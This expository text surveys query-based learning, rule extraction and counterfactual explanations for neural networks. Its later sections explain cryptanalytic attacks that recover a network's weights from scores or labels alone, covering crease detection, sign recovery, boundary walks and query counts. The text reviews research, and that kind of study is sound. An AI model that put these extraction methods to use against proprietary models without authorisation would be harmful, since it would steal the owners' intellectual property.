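The experiment supports boundary points as the better use of a limited number of labels, but it does not measure how much better they are. Lu and colleagues compared plots without giving error rates, and they showed only one network of each kind. Labeling also took no effort, because the labels came from a formula for the triangle.

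### When people supply the labels

In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a network to recognize handwritten digits by asking people to label synthetic images. The algorithm, which Baum had published a year earlier, bisects between examples with different labels and needs every new label to be right. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) recount in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* that the attempt failed because people labeled the images very inconsistently. A typical image was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7.

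Asking people again and taking a vote helps only if their errors vary between attempts. Some blurry inputs may have no true label. Angluin and colleagues therefore let the oracle answer "I don't know" and accepted a learned rule that labels such inputs either way. They found efficient algorithms of this kind for some simple logical formulas, but not for neural networks.

Another solution is to select queries from random inputs instead of constructing them. Freund, Seung and colleagues studied a learner that receives a stream of random inputs and asks for a label only when a committee of classifiers disagrees. They also cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for a general guarantee of accuracy. The label of a constructed input does not show which inputs occur often enough to matter.

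Active learning, the current name for letting a learner choose what to label, mostly uses a pool of real, unlabelled inputs. A common rule is to pick the inputs whose two highest scores are closest. If the pool contained (−1, 0), (0.9, 0.2) and (2, 0), where the example network's F is 2, 0.2 and −2, the developer would have (0.9, 0.2) labelled first. People can usually recognize real images, even ambiguous ones, but this approach cannot correct a misplaced piece of boundary if no input in the pool lies near it.

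Adversarial training also uses synthetic inputs, but without an oracle to label them. Suppose (0.9, 0.6) is a training example of class A and changes of up to 0.3 are allowed. The training procedure finds (1.2, 0.6), which the network labels B, and trains the network to label it A. This moves the boundary to the right, as the oracle's answer did in Hwang's method, but here the label is only assumed to be correct. If the true class changes within that distance, the network learns a wrong label. This can happen, because people in digit experiments by Jacobsen and colleagues often saw a different digit after a permitted change.

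### Turning boundary points into rules

Saad's dissertation, *Inversion for explanation capability of neural networks and query-based learning*, applies inversion to both retraining and explanation. An explanation has to cover the stretches of boundary between the computed points as well as the points themselves. Saad and Wunsch's algorithm, HYPINV, describes the boundary with hyperplanes, flat surfaces that are straight lines in two dimensions.

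From a training input, the algorithm follows the gradient to a boundary point p and computes the gradient g of the score gap there. The hyperplane through p perpendicular to g gives the rule that an input x is on A's side if g·(x − p) > 0. Three boundary points of the example network give three rules.

| Boundary point | Gradient of F | Rule for class A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) | x1 < 1 |
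| (0.8, 1.2) | (−1, −1) | x1 + x2 < 2 |
| (0.8, −1.2) | (−1, 1) | x1 − x2 < 2 |

An input belongs to class A if it satisfies all three rules, and to class B otherwise. Except for ties, the rules give every input the same label as the network does.

Fidelity is the share of inputs for which the rules and the network agree. On the square where both inputs lie between −2 and 2, the first rule alone has a fidelity of 93.8%, the first two together reach 96.9%, and all three reach 100%. Fidelity depends on which inputs are tested. If both inputs range from −10 to 10, the first rule's fidelity falls to 79.8%, because the slanted parts of the boundary then matter more. Perfectly faithful rules also reproduce the network's mistakes, since fidelity measures agreement with the network rather than with the correct labels.

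Saad and Wunsch report that HYPINV can reach any desired fidelity, but higher fidelity requires more complex rules. For example, if class A fills a circle, four rules whose lines touch the circle enclose an area 27% larger than the circle. Eight rules reduce the excess to 5.5%, and sixteen reduce it to 1.3%. With many inputs, even one rule can be hard to read. A hyperplane rule for digit images may be a weighted sum of 784 pixels.

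*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) compares methods by fidelity and by the number of rules and conditions. One of its own methods builds an exact decision tree from the on and off states of the hidden units. For the example network, such a tree would first test which units are on and would have seven leaves, one for each polygon in the exact map of the network's two regions. The three hyperplane rules describe the same regions more briefly because they specify only the boundary, without the units' states.

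Sharygina, Labbaf and colleagues call inversion methods global but only approximate. The three rules in the example are exact, but someone who had only sampled boundary points could not rule out a fourth piece of boundary. Only the exact methods for ReLU networks can do that.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation concerns one decision. It describes a change to the input that would have led to a different label, for example: "With an income £3,000 higher, the bank's model would have approved the loan." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized the idea in 2017. They search for an input x′ that minimizes

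λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the original input, y′ the desired output and d a distance. This is a distance penalty of the kind Lu and colleagues rejected, but with the weight on the output error. Raising λ until the output is close enough to y′ avoids the problem of stopping well short of the target. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary use the nearest boundary point itself as an explanation.

For the input (0.2, 0.6), which the example network labels A, the nearest boundary point is (1, 0.6). The explanation is that the network would have labeled the input B if x1 had been just over 1. This is true of the network, but it may not describe a change that anyone could make.

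One reason is that some features cannot change. If x1 were a person's age at the time of application, only x2 could vary, and the nearest boundary point would be (0.2, 1.8). The required change would then be 1.2 instead of 0.8.

The choice of units can also affect which explanation a person receives. The boundary point (0.8, 1.2) is only slightly farther from the input than (1, 0.6). If changes to x1 count for more than about 1.12 times as much as changes to x2, the nearest point moves to the slanted part of the boundary. The advice then changes from "raise x1 by 0.8" to roughly "raise x1 by 0.53 and x2 by 0.67". Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies. This puts years and pounds on a comparable scale, but one may still be harder to change than the other.

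The nearest point may also be a combination of features that never occurs. For image classifiers, it is typically an adversarial example, which is the original picture with faint noise added. Such a point shows that the decision was fragile but doesn't give a reason that a person would recognize.

A search can hold some features fixed or use a prior to stay close to real data. The change it finds is then more plausible, but the size of that change no longer shows how close the original input was to the boundary. Even a plausible counterfactual describes only the model. For example, a higher recorded income may change the bank's decision without changing whether the applicant would repay the loan.

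### Three kinds of copy

A copy of a classifier can match the original in three ways:

- Equal labels: it gives every input the same label.
- Equal function: it gives every input the same logits.
- Equal weights: its weights are the same, apart from changes that cannot affect the output, such as listing the hidden units in a different order.

Networks with the same weights compute the same function, and networks that compute the same function assign the same labels, but the reverse is not true in either case. The three hyperplane rules copy the labels of the example network without computing any logits. Labels alone cannot determine the logits, however many are collected. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) point out in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that every label stays the same if all logits are multiplied by the same positive number, or if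 the same function of the input is added to all of them.

Different weights can also produce the same function. Doubling the weights that enter a ReLU and halving the weight that leaves it leaves the function unchanged, and a unit that never activates can have any outgoing weights. *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (Fefferman, 1994) showed that a sigmoid network's function determines its weights, apart from a few unavoidable symmetries. The theorem requires exact knowledge of the function and, as *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes, some further assumptions. It does not provide a practical way to compute the weights.

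### Finding hidden units by bisection

Baum's algorithm, which failed with human labellers, worked much better when another network labelled the inputs. Baum and Lang (1990), in *Constructing Hidden Units Using Examples and Queries*, used it to copy networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. The decision boundary of such a network runs along its hidden units' hyperplanes, so bisecting between two inputs with different labels finds a point on one of those hyperplanes.

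For a unit with n inputs, n suitable points on its hyperplane determine its weights up to a common factor. The algorithm finds the remaining points by moving a little away from the first and searching for the hyperplane again. It then bisects between other pairs of examples to find other units, and finally fits the output weights.

In five tests on random networks with 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, searches between 10,000 pairs of examples found at least 197 of the hidden units each time. The copies gave the correct label to at least 98% of inputs. The algorithm can miss a unit because several hyperplanes may pass between the same two examples, and each bisection finds only one.

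A copy can give nearly the same labels as the original network even if it lacks most of the original's hidden units. Baum and Lang also copied a network that decides whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd number of ones. They found only 46 of its 200 hidden units, but the copy was right 99.7% of the time. The missing units affect only strings with unusually many ones or zeros, which hardly ever occur at random.

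### Finding creases from scores

A ReLU network's decision boundary cuts across the hidden units' hyperplanes, so bisecting on labels does not directly locate the hidden units. But the score gap F has a crease wherever a unit switches on or off, and a searcher who sees scores can detect it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovers the weights from these creases.

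In the example network, the unit ReLU(x1−x2) switches at (0.3, 0.3), where F is 1.4. The searcher evaluates F one step of 0.1 away in each direction along a line, adds the two values and subtracts twice the value in the middle. The result is zero if there is no crease.

| Direction | F after a step forwards | F after a step backwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| x2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.1 |
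| x1 and x2 together | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The first two results are equal, so the unit's two weights have the same size. The third is zero, so they have opposite signs. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, −1), but the factor could be negative, since ReLU(x1−x2) and ReLU(x2−x1) switch along the same line. Finding out on which side of the line the unit is active is called sign recovery.

Once the first layer is known, the attack treats it as a fixed calculation and moves on to the next. The table gives results for three networks, described by their numbers of inputs, units in each hidden layer and outputs. The error is the largest difference between the outputs of the copy and the original for inputs between 0 and 1.

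| Network | Weights | Queries | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

These copies compute very nearly the same function as the original, but the attack needs favourable conditions. The attacker must know the architecture, submit any input, including ones that are not valid images, and see the raw output in 64-bit precision. The activation functions must also have sharp bends, because, as *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, smooth functions such as the sigmoid leave no creases to find.

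In general, the 2020 attack also took exponential time to recover the signs in deep networks. The 2023 paper introduced a polynomial-time method for this step and demonstrated it on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 units each.

### Finding bends from labels

A searcher who sees only labels can't detect the crease at (0.3, 0.3), because the network labels every nearby input A. The searcher can detect a crease only where it crosses the decision boundary and bends it. The example network's boundary bends at (1, 1), where the unit ReLU(x1−x2) switches, and at (1, −1), where ReLU(x1+x2) switches.

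Bisection and normal estimation show which way each piece of the boundary faces, but not how fast F changes across it. The gradients of F are therefore (−a, 0) on the vertical segment, (−b, −b) on the upper slanted line and (−c, c) on the lower one, with a, b and c positive but unknown. A searcher who knows that the network has only two hidden units can find the ratios between a, b and c. At least one unit must be on along each piece, because with both off the gradient would be zero and there would be no boundary. The only consistent arrangement is that both are on along the vertical segment and a different one is on along each slanted line. The first gradient is then the sum of the other two, so b = c = a/2.

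F is continuous, so the formulas for neighbouring pieces must agree where a unit switches. For the bend at (1, 1), this means

a(1 − x1) = (a/2)(2 − x1 − x2),

which simplifies to x1 = x2, the line on which ReLU(x1−x2) switches. The other bend gives x1 = −x2 in the same way. The searcher has now recovered both hidden units and knows F up to the factor a. The labels cannot determine that factor or the separate logits.

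Larger networks have too many units for such a shortcut, so an attack has to combine several bends caused by the same unit. With d inputs, the unit's hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, and the surface where the hyperplane meets a flat piece of the decision boundary has d − 2. The two normals at a bend determine that surface. For a first-layer unit, two such surfaces from different parts of the boundary are normally enough to determine the whole hyperplane.

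*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) was the first in this line of work to recover weights from labels. Its method took exponential time to determine the signs and was tested only on networks with at most four hidden units. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced the exponential step with walks along the boundary. The walks start at a bend and go in both directions until a unit in a later layer causes another bend. This usually happens sooner on the side where the target unit is active, because its output then adds to the changes that reach later layers.

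The difference can be slight. If the correct side wins 55% of the time, it takes about 1,000 walks to be 99% sure of one unit's sign.

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They recovered the signs of all 832 units, and most weights to at least 18 bits of precision. This tested the method's parts rather than a complete attack from labels, because they computed the gradients from the known weights, assumed that all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, and left out the time needed to work out which bends belong to the same unit.

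Without these shortcuts, estimating the normals would take more than 100 billion queries. Carlini and colleagues mention about a million bends, each of which requires two normals, and estimating a normal coordinate by coordinate takes about 61,000 queries. Weight recovery also needs more precise normals than this estimate assumes.

A unit that is always on causes another problem, because it never bends the boundary. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found such units in networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The number of random Gaussian queries needed to make them switch could grow exponentially with the network's depth. Failing to recover them also causes errors in later layers. The paper presents a modified algorithm that can handle them.

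Ito and colleagues recover signs without further queries by comparing the unit's weight vector with the boundary normals on the two sides of a bend. At (1, 1) in the example network, the cosine of the angle between the weight vector (1, −1) and the normal is 0.71 on the side where the unit is on and 0 on the other, where it has no influence. In a larger network, other units affect both normals, so one bend is not enough, and Ito and colleagues compare how widely the cosines vary over about 50 bends. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 units, this gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 units in layers 2 to 5.

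They then carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and were trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The attack recovered every unit except those that were never or almost never on. It required knowledge of the architecture, unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic.

The copies gave the same label as the originals for over 98% of 100,000 inputs of Gaussian noise. However, image classifiers can give the same label to large areas of noise, so a copy that always returned that label could also score well. The recovered units are better evidence that the attack worked. A separate test would be needed to measure how often the copies agree with the originals on real images of digits and clothing.
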